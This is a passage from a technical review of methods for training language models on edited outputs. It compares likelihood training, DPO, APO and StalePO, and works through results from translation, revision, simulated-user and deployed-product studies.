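| Also ignoring words after the first error | 2.944 | 4.091 |
| DPO on whole translations | 3.792 | 4.072 |

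The difference between the second and third rows shows the effect of the penalty alone. On this metric, the penalty brought a significant improvement in English-German but not in Chinese-English. Ignoring everything after the first error helped more in English-German, which supports the concern that words after a mistake are poor training examples. Replacing unlikelihood with reversed likelihood in the full method worsened the scores to 3.477 and 4.730. The model is small, but this is the most direct comparison of the two penalties on human feedback, and unlikelihood gave clearly better results.

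### When the model has overtaken the corrections

In *StalePO*, the most recent study, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) wanted to train GPT-OSS 120B, an open model with 120 billion parameters, on corrections that Amazon had collected for older translation systems. The age of such corrections becomes a bigger problem as models improve. GPT-OSS's own translations were already better than the edited ones in most respects, but the edited ones followed Amazon's style guide more closely. The translators' edits also stayed close to the old output. In the Hindi data, 55.3% of the edited texts were closer to the old system's translation and only 23.7% were closer to the new model's.

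The loss in StalePO treats neither version as a text to imitate. With r for the implicit reward, its main part is

σ(r(E)) − σ(r(E) − r(O)).

At the start of training, the two terms cancel for the edited text, and training pushes down only the probability of the original. As the gap widens, it starts to push down the probability of the edited text too. Another term penalises any fall in the probability of a translation that the new model wrote before training. The method also adds to each reward a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved at every token.

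For English-Hindi, the researchers trained on about 24,000 corrections they had selected for style and punctuation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged 5,000 new translations on seven aspects of quality. The table shows the change in percentage points from the untrained model.

| Training | Pass all seven checks | Style | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood on the edited text | +1.8 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
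| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| StalePO without the token-level measure | +7.4 | +15.4 | −6.4 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | +20.9 | −5.4 |

Professional translators checked 2,000 of the segments and found a similar overall gain of 13.8 points, but a 3.5-point loss in accuracy. On unselected English-Turkish corrections, the gain was only 4.6 points, and no human checked this result. Each result comes from a single training run. Dhaipule and colleagues write that old feedback produces gains only when all three mechanisms are combined, but the version without the token-level measure achieved half of the improvement.

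Likelihood training raised BLEU, the usual measure of word sequences shared with the edited text, from 37.4 to 45.8, while StalePO lowered it to 36.4. The likelihood-trained model scored higher because it had learned to reproduce the old corrections, which were no longer the best translations available.

For Russian, by contrast, the corrections were far better than anything Tower-Base could write, and imitation was essential. An edit is evidence that the new version is better than the draft it replaced, but not that it is better than what another model would write. Dhaipule and colleagues therefore recommend imitation when the edited texts are better than the model's own. A developer with a store of old corrections can test this by having translators compare a sample of them with the new model's translations.

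## A stronger model's revisions

Corrections of an older system's output can be worse than what a newer model would write. This problem should not arise if a stronger model edits answers written by the model being trained. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers and GPT-4 Turbo edited them. They call the method contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR).

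GPT-4 Turbo was prompted to act as a teacher who makes a student's answer clearer, more correct and more engaging with minimal changes, and who copies everything that needs no correction. In one example, a user asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to a table of five restaurants. Llama counts two Paris restaurants in one line of its answer and three in the next. The revision corrects the first count but also adds praise of Paris as a culinary capital, which doesn't fix an error.

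### Four datasets from the same prompts

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made four sets of pairs from 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In the table, overlap is the share of distinct tokens across the two texts that appear in both, and distance is the average number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other.

| Dataset | Chosen text | Rejected text | Overlap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
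| Revisions | GPT-4 Turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43% | 1,108 |
| Judged, same model | the better of two answers by Llama | the worse one | 39% | 1,258 |
| Judged, other models | the better of two answers by other models | the worse one | 18% | 1,203 |
| New answers | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 |

In both the revisions and the new answers, Llama wrote one text in each pair and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the other. GPT-4 Turbo started from Llama's draft only for the revisions, so comparing the two sets tests whether it helps to keep the paired texts close. Llama wrote both texts in the judged pairs from the same model, so these pairs show what it can learn from GPT-4 Turbo's choices alone. The pairs from other models show what happens when the texts are also unrelated to Llama's own mistakes. Models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80%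 of the chosen texts in that set.

The revisions are much larger than the edits to the clinicians' notes, where 6% of the tokens changed. A revision overlaps with its draft only slightly more than two answers that Llama wrote independently overlap with each other, and the average edit distance between revision and draft is more than 1,100 characters. The experiment therefore tests rewritten answers that keep the outline of the original, and its results may not hold for small edits such as a corrected dose.

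### Fixing the direction of each text

DPO does not determine whether each text becomes more or less probable. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that which change is right depends on how good the chosen text is compared with what the model already writes. Suppose the chosen texts score 8 out of 10 for quality and the rejected ones 6, but the model's own answers usually score 9. Making the chosen texts more probable would then make the model worse, even though every preference label is correct.

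Their remedy is anchored preference optimisation (APO), a family of losses that fix the direction in advance. With r for the implicit reward, E for the chosen text and O for the rejected one, the two main variants are

APO-zero: L = −σ(r(E)) + σ(r(O))

APO-down: L = σ(r(E)) − σ(r(E) − r(O)).

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text, which suits chosen texts that are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected text's more, and suits chosen texts that are worse. StalePO, the method for outdated translations, later used the APO-down formula as its main term.

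The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Writing δ(z) for this, the gradients are

APO-zero: −β × [δ(r(E)) × gradient of log p(E) − δ(r(O)) × gradient of log p(O)]

The gradient of the APO-down loss is β × δ(r(E)) × gradient of log p(E) − β × δ(r(E) − r(O)) × [gradient of log p(E) − gradient of log p(O)].

APO-zero gives each text its own weight, δ, which depends on how far the text's reward has moved since training began. The weight is 0.25 when the reward is zero and shrinks as the reward moves in either direction. If other examples have pushed the chosen text's reward down to −2 while the rejected text's reward has stayed at 0, APO-zero reduces the weight on the chosen text to 0.105, whereas DPO raises the weight on the pair to 0.88. Contradictory edits therefore affect APO-zero less, but it also does less to restore the probability of a good text that has become less likely.

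The separate weights also affect the words before the first edit, which both texts share. Under DPO, the gradients from these words cancel. Under APO-zero, they cancel only at the start of training, when both weights are 0.25. If the rewards reach 0.5 for the chosen text and −2 for the rejected one, the weights are 0.235 and 0.105, so the loss raises the probability of the shared opening. Under APO-down, the gradients from the opening cancel in the loss's second term but not in its first, so the loss keeps lowering the probability of words that the editor chose to keep.

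### One loss gained, another lost

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama for 18 passes through each dataset and saved a checkpoint after each pass. They tested every checkpoint on MixEval-Hard, which combines difficult questions from 16 benchmarks and produces model rankings similar to those from human votes. Llama scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version before this training. Each cell below gives the largest gain among the 18 checkpoints, then the mean gain, in percentage points.

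| Training | Revisions | Judged, same model | Judged, other models | New answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood on chosen text | 0.95, −1.63 | 0.65, −0.91 | – | 2.45, 0.49 |
| DPO | 0.55, −1.68 | 4.00, 0.56 | 1.10, −0.74 | −5.00, −6.94 |
| APO-zero | 7.65, 2.93 | 4.65, 0.02 | 0.80, −1.99 | −1.70, −2.72 |
| APO-down | −1.05, −5.22 | 3.65, 1.60 | 2.70, 0.64 | −6.50, −12.51 |

These figures come from the paper's 2025 journal version. The 2024 preprint lists 0.65 and −0.91 for likelihood training on the revisions, the same values as for the judged pairs from the same model. One cell is empty because the journal's largest gain (−1.95) is lower than its mean (−1.63), which is impossible.

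The revisions were the best data in the experiment when used with APO-zero, but training on them with DPO lowered the average score and did worse than training on either set of judged pairs. A developer who had tried only DPO would therefore have concluded that the revisions were hardly worth paying for.

The gain of 7.65 points closes 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo, but it is the best of 18 results on the same test. The 18 gains have a mean of 2.93 and a standard deviation of 1.98. If they were independent draws from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the best would be about 6.5 on average. Successive checkpoints are not independent, but choosing the best result could still explain most of the difference between 2.93 and 7.65. Means are a fairer comparison, and APO-zero's is 4.6 points higher than DPO's. More than half of the 7.65 points come from one benchmark,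 the general-knowledge quiz TriviaQA, where the score rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the score fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

A second version of MixEval-Hard, from August 2024, has different questions. APO-zero was again the best loss for the revisions, with a maximum gain of 5.95 and a mean gain of 4.39. But DPO's maximum and mean gains on the revisions were now 5.05 and 2.77, almost the same as on judged pairs from the same model (5.20 and 2.71). The revisions were therefore poor data for DPO only on the first version's questions. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers, training on the revisions with APO-zero raised the length-adjusted win rate by 5.1 points, less than the 7.6 points from APO-down on judged pairs from the same model.

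The rule for choosing between the two APO variants also has mixed support. APO-down did better on pairs from other models, as expected, since most of the chosen texts there came from weaker models. For judged pairs from the same model, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero, which had the largest single gain, but APO-down did better on average on both versions of the test.

### Why the new answers did harm

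On GPT-4 Turbo's new answers, plain likelihood training worked best, and every contrastive loss lowered the score, including APO-zero, which the rule favours here. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant differences. A new answer can differ from Llama's in outline, length and tone as well as in correctness, and a contrastive loss trains the model on all of these differences. Likelihood training avoids this problem because it never penalises Llama's answer.

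The closeness of the revisions to the drafts seems to have mattered in its own right, at least for APO-zero. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes instead that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen texts, and that more contrast between the texts helps largely because it improves the chosen ones. That does not fit this case well, because the revisions were probably no better to learn from than the new answers. Imitating the revisions lowered the mean score by 1.63 points, while imitating the new answers raised it by 0.49.

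Another experiment in the paper complicates this conclusion. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues split every pair into two separate examples, one labelled good and one bad, and trained with an unpaired version of APO-zero. The ordinary APO-zero loss has no term that combines the two texts, so if the labels have equal weight, splitting the pairs leaves the total loss the same, apart from a constant, and changes only which texts appear together in a training step. Yet on the revisions, the largest gain fell from 7.65 to 1.40, and the mean from 2.93 to −1.49.

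One possible reason is that the opposing pushes on shared words largely cancel when both versions are in the same step, but cancel less exactly when they are in different steps, because the optimiser then rescales each push separately. This would matter most for similar texts, and splitting the judged pairs from the same model did little harm (4.35 and 1.31, against 4.65 and 0.02). Alternatively, two training runs might differ by several points by chance. The paper reports one run for each combination, and its standard deviations describe variation between checkpoints of that run, so they can't show which explanation is right.

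### Higher rewards, lower probabilities

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of 100 held-out pairs from each dataset. Before training, Llama assigned high probability to its own answers and low probability to GPT-4 Turbo's revisions, because the revisions contain wording that Llama would rarely produce. Training with DPO or either form of APO gave the revisions higher implicit rewards than the originals, but the models still ranked the originals higher by absolute probability.

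The model trained with APO-zero still gave better answers. GPT-4 Turbo's revision is only one of many good answers, so a model can improve without ever giving that exact wording a higher probability than its own original answer. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues leave open whether training should continue until the revision is the more probable of the two or only shift the probabilities slightly. The choice affects which loss to use. The contrastive part of CPO, which has no reference model, weights a pair by the current difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. If the original's log-probability is 50 higher and β is 0.1, that weight starts at 0.993, compared with 0.5 for DPO.

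The curves also show that APO-zero led to the highest rewards for both texts and APO-down to the lowest. DPO behaved like APO-zero in the first steps and then like APO-down, lowering the rewards for the rest of training. Rewards should not fall for revisions that are better than the model's own answers, so this may explain DPO's weak result on them.

But you can't tell from the curves whether a model is improving. They looked very similar for the revisions and the new answers, even though APO-zero raised the benchmark score with the revisions and lowered it with the new answers.

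### Later tests of revisions and anchoring

Revisions by a stronger model have also caused difficulty for DPO in models that describe images. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) examined 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. Ordinary DPO hardly changed the revised answers' average log-probability per token. The paper's own method, which changes the model before the DPO stage, raised their probability significantly, and most of the change from the original model happened before DPO began. This resembles the Russian translation experiment, in which the model needed likelihood training before it could benefit from a contrast.

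Anchoring has helped in another setting where DPO lowered the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected texts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) teaches models new words for concepts, and its early experiments with DPO produced degenerate text. Training became much more stable with APO-up, which adds a term to the DPO loss that rewards making the preferred text more probable than it was at the start. This reward levels off as the probability rises.

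The broadest comparison is less favourable to APO-zero. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight losses separately, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had used one learning rate and β = 0.1 for every loss, which may have suited APO-zero better than DPO. Trained on UltraFeedback's judged pairs, Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.3% on Arena-Hard with APO-zero and 19.0% with DPO, each with an interval of about ±1.8 points. When Llama 3.2 3B summarised Reddit posts, its win rate was 92.6% with APO-zero and 91.2% with DPO, a difference of seven summaries out of 500.

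For Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all four losses that use the difference between the two texts' scores beat all four that, like APO-zero, score each text separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the separate losses use some of the model's capacity to keep changing the probabilities of texts in pairs it already orders correctly. They did not test revisions, so DPO might still be worse on those.

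*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, compared several losses on SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters. APO-zero scored 15 to 20 points higher than likelihood training on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and had the best overall results on other tests. For the model's reasoning mode, the chosen answers came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. These answers were unrelated, so APO-zero does not always need closely matched texts. Unlike in the experiment with GPT-4 Turbo's new answers, though, the model in training had not written the rejected text.

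Text length may also affect how well APO-zero works. Its weights depend on the total change in a text's log-probability, so they shrink sooner for long texts. If each of 400 tokens becomes 5% more probable, the reward at β = 0.1 is about 2 and the weight falls from 0.25 to about 0.1. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes versions of DPO and APO-zero that divide each reward by the text's length. This would keep a long revision from losing its influence so early.

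Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of the four datasets on a newer model. StalePO comes closest to testing anchoring on people's edits, and its gains support lowering the likelihood of both texts when the model writes better than its editors. But StalePO combines the APO-down formula with other terms, so the gains can't be credited to anchoring alone.

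## Simulated users' edits, and a theory of which loss should win

In the experiments described so far, imitating the edited text sometimes worked better than DPO and sometimes worse. Misra and colleagues offer a theory of when each should work better. They model users' edits as a random process, derive bounds on each training method's error, and test the predictions with language models simulating users.

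### Edit distance as a cost

An edit supplies a text to imitate, a preference, and an edit distance, which measures how much the draft was changed. To learn from the edit distance, a developer could train a separate model to predict it for each draft, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model write drafts with low predicted distances. Misra and colleagues derived an error bound for a cautious version of this method but did not test that version because it is hard to implement. In their experiments, they used edit distance mainly to evaluate the trained models.

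Edit distance measures the user's work rather than the seriousness of the mistakes, and it can reward invented facts. Suppose a clinician wants a note to include "potassium was 4.3", a result the model has never seen. If the draft leaves it out, the clinician has to insert three words. If the draft guesses "potassium was 4.0", the clinician only has to substitute one. If the clinician doesn't want the result in the note at all, removing the guess takes three deletions. Guessing therefore requires fewer edits on average when clinicians want the result in more than 60% of notes. The problem is realistic, because clinicians often added facts the model could not have known in the notes that Jeong and colleagues examined.

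### The balance assumption

The theory compares each trained model with an ideal one. If c(y) is the average cost of editing a draft y, the ideal model is

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(−c(y)/β) / Z.

This is the best possible model from the derivation of DPO, with −c(y) as the reward.

Write q(E|O) for the probability that a user who receives the draft O turns it into E. The balance assumption is

q(E|O) / q(O|E) = p*(E) / p*(O).

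If the ideal model would write E four times as often as O, then users are four times as likely to change O into E as the reverse. Users may sometimes make a text worse, but they improve it more often.

The assumption makes edited pairs fit the Bradley-Terry model, which DPO requires. A pair containing E and O can arise in two ways. The model may write O and the user change it to E, which has probability p_ref(O) × q(E|O), or the model may write E and the user change it to O, which has probability p_ref(E) × q(O|E). Given such a pair, the odds that E is the edited version are

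[p_ref(O) × q(E|O)] / [p_ref(E) × q(O|E)] = [p_ref(O) / p_ref(E)] × [p*(E) / p*(O)].

Inserting the formula for p* cancels both p_ref and Z and leaves exp((c(O) − c(E))/β). Converting these odds to a probability gives

P(E preferred to O) = σ((c(O) − c(E))/β).

The derivation in the paper's main text omits the division by β, but the appendix includes it. For β = 0.1 and a cost difference of 0.2, the probability is 88% with the division and 55% without it.

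The factor also means that the theory does not cover the ordinary DPO loss. If preferences follow this formula, that loss is lowest when the log-odds of E against O have changed by (c(O) − c(E))/β², but reaching the ideal model requires a change of only (c(O) − c(E))/β. At β = 0.1, the change is therefore ten times too large. Misra and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by leaving β out of the DPO loss, but their experiments use the ordinary loss.

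The balance assumption also fails if users always correct a mistake and never introduce it. In that case, q(O|E) is 0 and the ratio on the left is infinite, so the ideal model would have to give the mistaken text a probability of exactly 0. The formula for p* does not allow this at any finite cost. One-sided preferences of this kind were the reason for developing IPO.

The ideal model also depends on the reference model, but users' habits presumably don't depend on which model wrote the draft. A user who satisfies the assumption for one reference model will therefore generally violate it for another with the same β. The paper's worked example avoids this problem by leaving p_ref out of the formula for p*, which is equivalent to using a reference model that assigns every text the same probability.

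### The error that imitation leaves

A second assumption is that users turn any draft into the single best text with probability at least γ. The value of γ is close to 1 for users who fix everything at once and close to 0 for those who make one small improvement at a time.

With unlimited data, imitation teaches the model to write texts as users leave them after one round of editing. Misra and colleagues use the total variation distance to measure how far the resulting model is from the ideal. This distance is 0 when two models give every text the same probability and 1 when they never produce the same text. They prove that one round of editing multiplies the distance to the ideal by at most 1 − γ. If the reference model starts at a distance of 0.6, imitation can leave a distance of up to 0.06 with γ = 0.9, and up to 0.54 with γ = 0.1.

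More edits of the same model's drafts do not lower this limit, but edits of a better model's drafts do. In the appendix, they analyse an algorithm that retrains the model on edits, collects edits of the new model's drafts, and repeats. Ignoring sampling error, each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.1, ten rounds would reduce a distance of 0.6 to at most about 0.21. They did not test this algorithm.

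### The data that DPO needs

The bound for DPO has no such remainder. Given enough edits, the error falls below any chosen level, however little each user improves a draft. The number of edits needed depends on how well they cover the texts that the trained model might write. The paper expresses this as a coverage coefficient, which compares a model's errors in scoring texts it would write with its errors on the training pairs. The coefficient should be small for a model that stays close to the reference model, but it can be very large for one that drifts towards texts nobody edited, as happens in likelihood displacement.

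The bound also grows roughly sevenfold for each unit added to the largest reward difference the models can express. Developers can therefore use it to see which quantities matter, but not to work out how many edits to collect.

The printed proof has a gap because it treats the training pairs as if the reference model had written one text and the ideal model had independently written the other. Under the balance assumption, this is true only if users ignore the draft and write their own text. Defining the coefficient in terms of real edited pairs would repair the proof but could make the coefficient much larger, because light edits produce pairs of nearly identical texts, which reveal little about how a model ranks very different ones.

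### Strong and weak users

To test the theory, Misra and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to summarise articles and write emails, and Qwen 3 32B to edit the results. Each task used articles from four sources, and each source had its own list of style preferences, such as bullet points, brevity or a professional greeting. Llama was given neither the list nor the name of the source, so it had to infer the preferred style from the article.

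A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy every preference on the list. A "weak" user picked only some of the preferences to satisfy each time, which corresponds to a smaller γ. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user. They tested the trained models on 200 new texts per task, always with the strong user.

The table shows edit cost, which is the number of word-level edits divided by the length of the draft, averaged over three runs. Lower is better. The column headings refer to the users who supplied the training edits.

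| Training | Summaries, strong users | Summaries, weak users | Emails, strong users | Emails, weak users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Likelihood | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO plus likelihood | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among the three during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for summaries match the prediction for imitation, which helped a lot with strong users' edits and hardly at all with weak users' edits. For emails, the difference between 0.42 and 0.45 is within the variation between runs.

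The theory predicts that the user's strength should matter less for DPO. This held for emails, but on summaries DPO did worse with the more thorough edits, and even worse than no training. DPO beat imitation on weak users' summaries (0.83 for DPO and 0.93 for imitation), but imitation's result varied by 0.19 between runs. The lead disappeared when Llama 3.3 70B played the user at test time (0.78 for DPO and 0.77 for imitation). On emails, DPO beat imitation with both kinds of user, so weak edits alone can't explain its advantage there.

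The largest gains came from combining DPO with a likelihood loss. On summaries, the cost fell from 0.54 with imitation alone to 0.21 with the combination for strong users, and from 0.93 to 0.36 for weak ones. The models trained on the same edits, so contrasting the edited text with the original seems to have helped a great deal. But on weak users' emails, the combination did no better than the untrained model.

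Misra and colleagues suspect the weight on the likelihood term was the cause. They tried weights of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and kept the settings that made 200 held-out edited texts most probable. This criterion favours models that predict the user's exact wording, but the model that predicts it best does not necessarily write the drafts that need the least editing.

Models trained with DPO, alone or with the likelihood term, also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the limit of 1,000 tokens. The researchers cut off each text once it began repeating 200 consecutive characters, and applied the same rule to every method. The costs in the table were therefore calculated on the shortened texts. Lai and colleagues also saw more repetition after DPO.

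Dividing the number of edits by the draft's length also distorts the comparison. A 100-word draft that needs 50 edits has a ratio of 0.5, while a 200-word draft that needs 80 has a ratio of only 0.4, although it takes more work to correct. A ratio above 1 is possible only if the edited text is longer than the draft, so the DPO-trained model must have written at least some summaries that were much too short for the user.

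All the simulated edits enforced written lists of preferences about style and format, so the results may not carry over to corrections of fact. The experiment also has no condition that, like SALT, applies an unlikelihood loss to the removed words, so it shows only that some form of contrast with the original can help.

### Choosing among models during use

Neither imitation nor DPO won everywhere, so Misra and colleagues also tried putting all three trained models into service and letting the users' edits decide between them. For each new text, the system calculates a score for every model,

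average cost so far − α × √(log t / N),

where t is the number of texts so far and N is how many of them that model wrote. The model with the lowest score writes the next draft. The subtracted term is large for models that the system has rarely tried, so it keeps testing them occasionally.

They set α to 150, roughly the untrained model's average edit cost before dividing by length. Suppose that after 100 texts, one model has written 20 with an average of 120 edits, and another has written 60 with an average of 80. Their scores are about 48 and 38, so the second model writes the next draft because its score is lower. If the first model had written only 10 texts with the same average, its score would be about 18 and it would write the next draft instead.

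This method did not have the lowest cost in any of the four settings, but it avoided the worst failures. The paper measures how far each method falls behind the best one in the setting where that gap is largest. The worst gap was 0.159 for this method and 0.161 for DPO plus likelihood, which is not a real difference when runs vary by up to 0.04. The averages in the table favour this method more clearly, with worst gaps of 0.08 and 0.15. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which could arise if the reported figures come from finding the worst gap in each run and then averaging.

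The comparison also favours this method, because only it learns from edits during the test. But the developer has to keep three models running, and users get some drafts from the weaker ones.

### Inferring preferences without training

Both writing tasks come from Gao and colleagues, who used edits without training the model. In their framework, PRELUDE, the system infers a written description of the user's preferences from past edits and adds it to the prompt. After each substantial edit, their algorithm, CIPHER, prompts the language model for a preference that would explain the edit and stores the answer. For a new input, it retrieves the descriptions stored for the most similar earlier inputs and merges them into one. If the user barely changes a draft, CIPHER keeps the description it used, because a model prompted to explain a nearly empty edit would wrongly infer that the user has no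 preferences.

GPT-4 wrote the drafts and simulated the user. When asked directly to edit, it changed every draft, even those that already met the user's preferences, so Gao and colleagues first had it judge whether any edit was necessary. Over 200 texts per task, CIPHER had the lowest total edit distance of the methods they compared. It needs at most three additional model calls per text, and users can read and correct the preferences it infers. It also avoids the cost of training a separate model for each user.

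Misra and colleagues did not test CIPHER, so it is unclear whether training reduces editing more than a written list of preferences does. A short description captures preferences such as "bullet points" more easily than the many separate facts and terms that experts correct.

### Edits from deployed products

Real users may edit much less thoroughly than strong simulated users. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, collected about 53,600 edits of AI-written code from 1,141 software developers. The developers abandoned 31% of the suggestions within 15 minutes. In 36% of cases, code they added made up less than 5% of the final version.

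A deleted code suggestion has no better version to imitate or prefer, so likelihood training and DPO can't use it. An unlikelihood loss could, but it would penalise the correct parts of the code along with the faulty ones.

Liang and colleagues then trained six small models on the edits to predict a developer's final code from the suggestion and the first edit. On 15 test problems, the best scored 0.53 out of 1, compared with 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 without this training. Most of the larger models' mistakes undid what the developer had just changed. The trained models changed an average of 1.5 lines unnecessarily, compared with 3.5 for the larger models. The study did not test whether training on edits leads to better first drafts.

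*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing losses in a deployed product. It describes a customer support system at the company T-Tech in which a model suggests the next step and a human operator accepts or corrects it. Most steps are actions in a program, such as opening a procedure, but some are messages to customers.

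They trained Qwen 2.5 7B by imitation on 170,000 examples from ordinary logs, then added 40,000 corrections. On 2,500 hard cases in which operators had rejected a suggestion, accuracy rose from 14.9% to 25.7%, while accuracy on ordinary cases stayed at about 71%. Preference optimisation, the family of methods that includes DPO, produced no gain from the same feedback.

Borovkov and colleagues blame noisy rejections and an uneven mix of actions. In a review of 9,370 rejections, they attributed 37.2% to operators' preferences or to optional steps. If the rejected action was also acceptable, imitating the correction does little harm, but a contrastive loss makes a good action less probable. The rejections were useful, however, for training a second model to predict whether an operator would accept a suggestion. The system takes important steps on its own only when this model predicts acceptance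 with enough confidence.

Other companies filter or rewrite the edits before training. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used corrections that Airbnb's support staff had made to automatic case notes. A language model and human reviewers checked the edited notes, and a stronger model rewrote those that failed, so some of the "edited" texts were not the staff's own. Only pairs with a clear improvement went into the training set.

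One round of ORPO on 8,000 examples raised a Mixtral model's overall score from 0.879 to 0.885, mainly because the notes became more complete. This improvement is small but statistically significant. Wu and colleagues did not compare ORPO with imitation of the same notes, so the result is only weak evidence about which loss to use.

Unsupported facts are harder to remove than matters of taste. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports that the available evidence fully supported only 74.8% of the factual claims in replies that support staff wrote themselves. The researchers rewrote the replies to remove unsupported claims, but this risked losing information that the customer needed. For later experiments, they switched to examples generated by a stronger model, which was given only the information available to the model being trained.

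Filtering out unsupported changes worked better on the simulated clinical edits of Jeong and colleagues. Nurse practitioners compared the trained models' summaries with the original model's for ten hospital stays. The original model's summaries were better supported by the records than those of the model trained on unfiltered edits in eight of the ten cases. The model trained on filtered edits produced summaries at least as well supported as the original's in nine. Removing more of the unsupported edits steadily improved accuracy and did little to reduce how closely the summaries matched what clinicians had written.

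Removing edits that seemed to reflect personal taste had a less consistent effect. It improved accuracy further for two of the three models, but the summaries then covered less of what clinicians had included. Some of these edits were probably useful to other clinicians too. However, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) estimated how much editing drafts of replies to patients would need, and found that preferences vary widely between clinicians. The best models it tested would reduce editing by an estimated 25 to 26%, and it concludes that further progress requires adapting models to individual clinicians.
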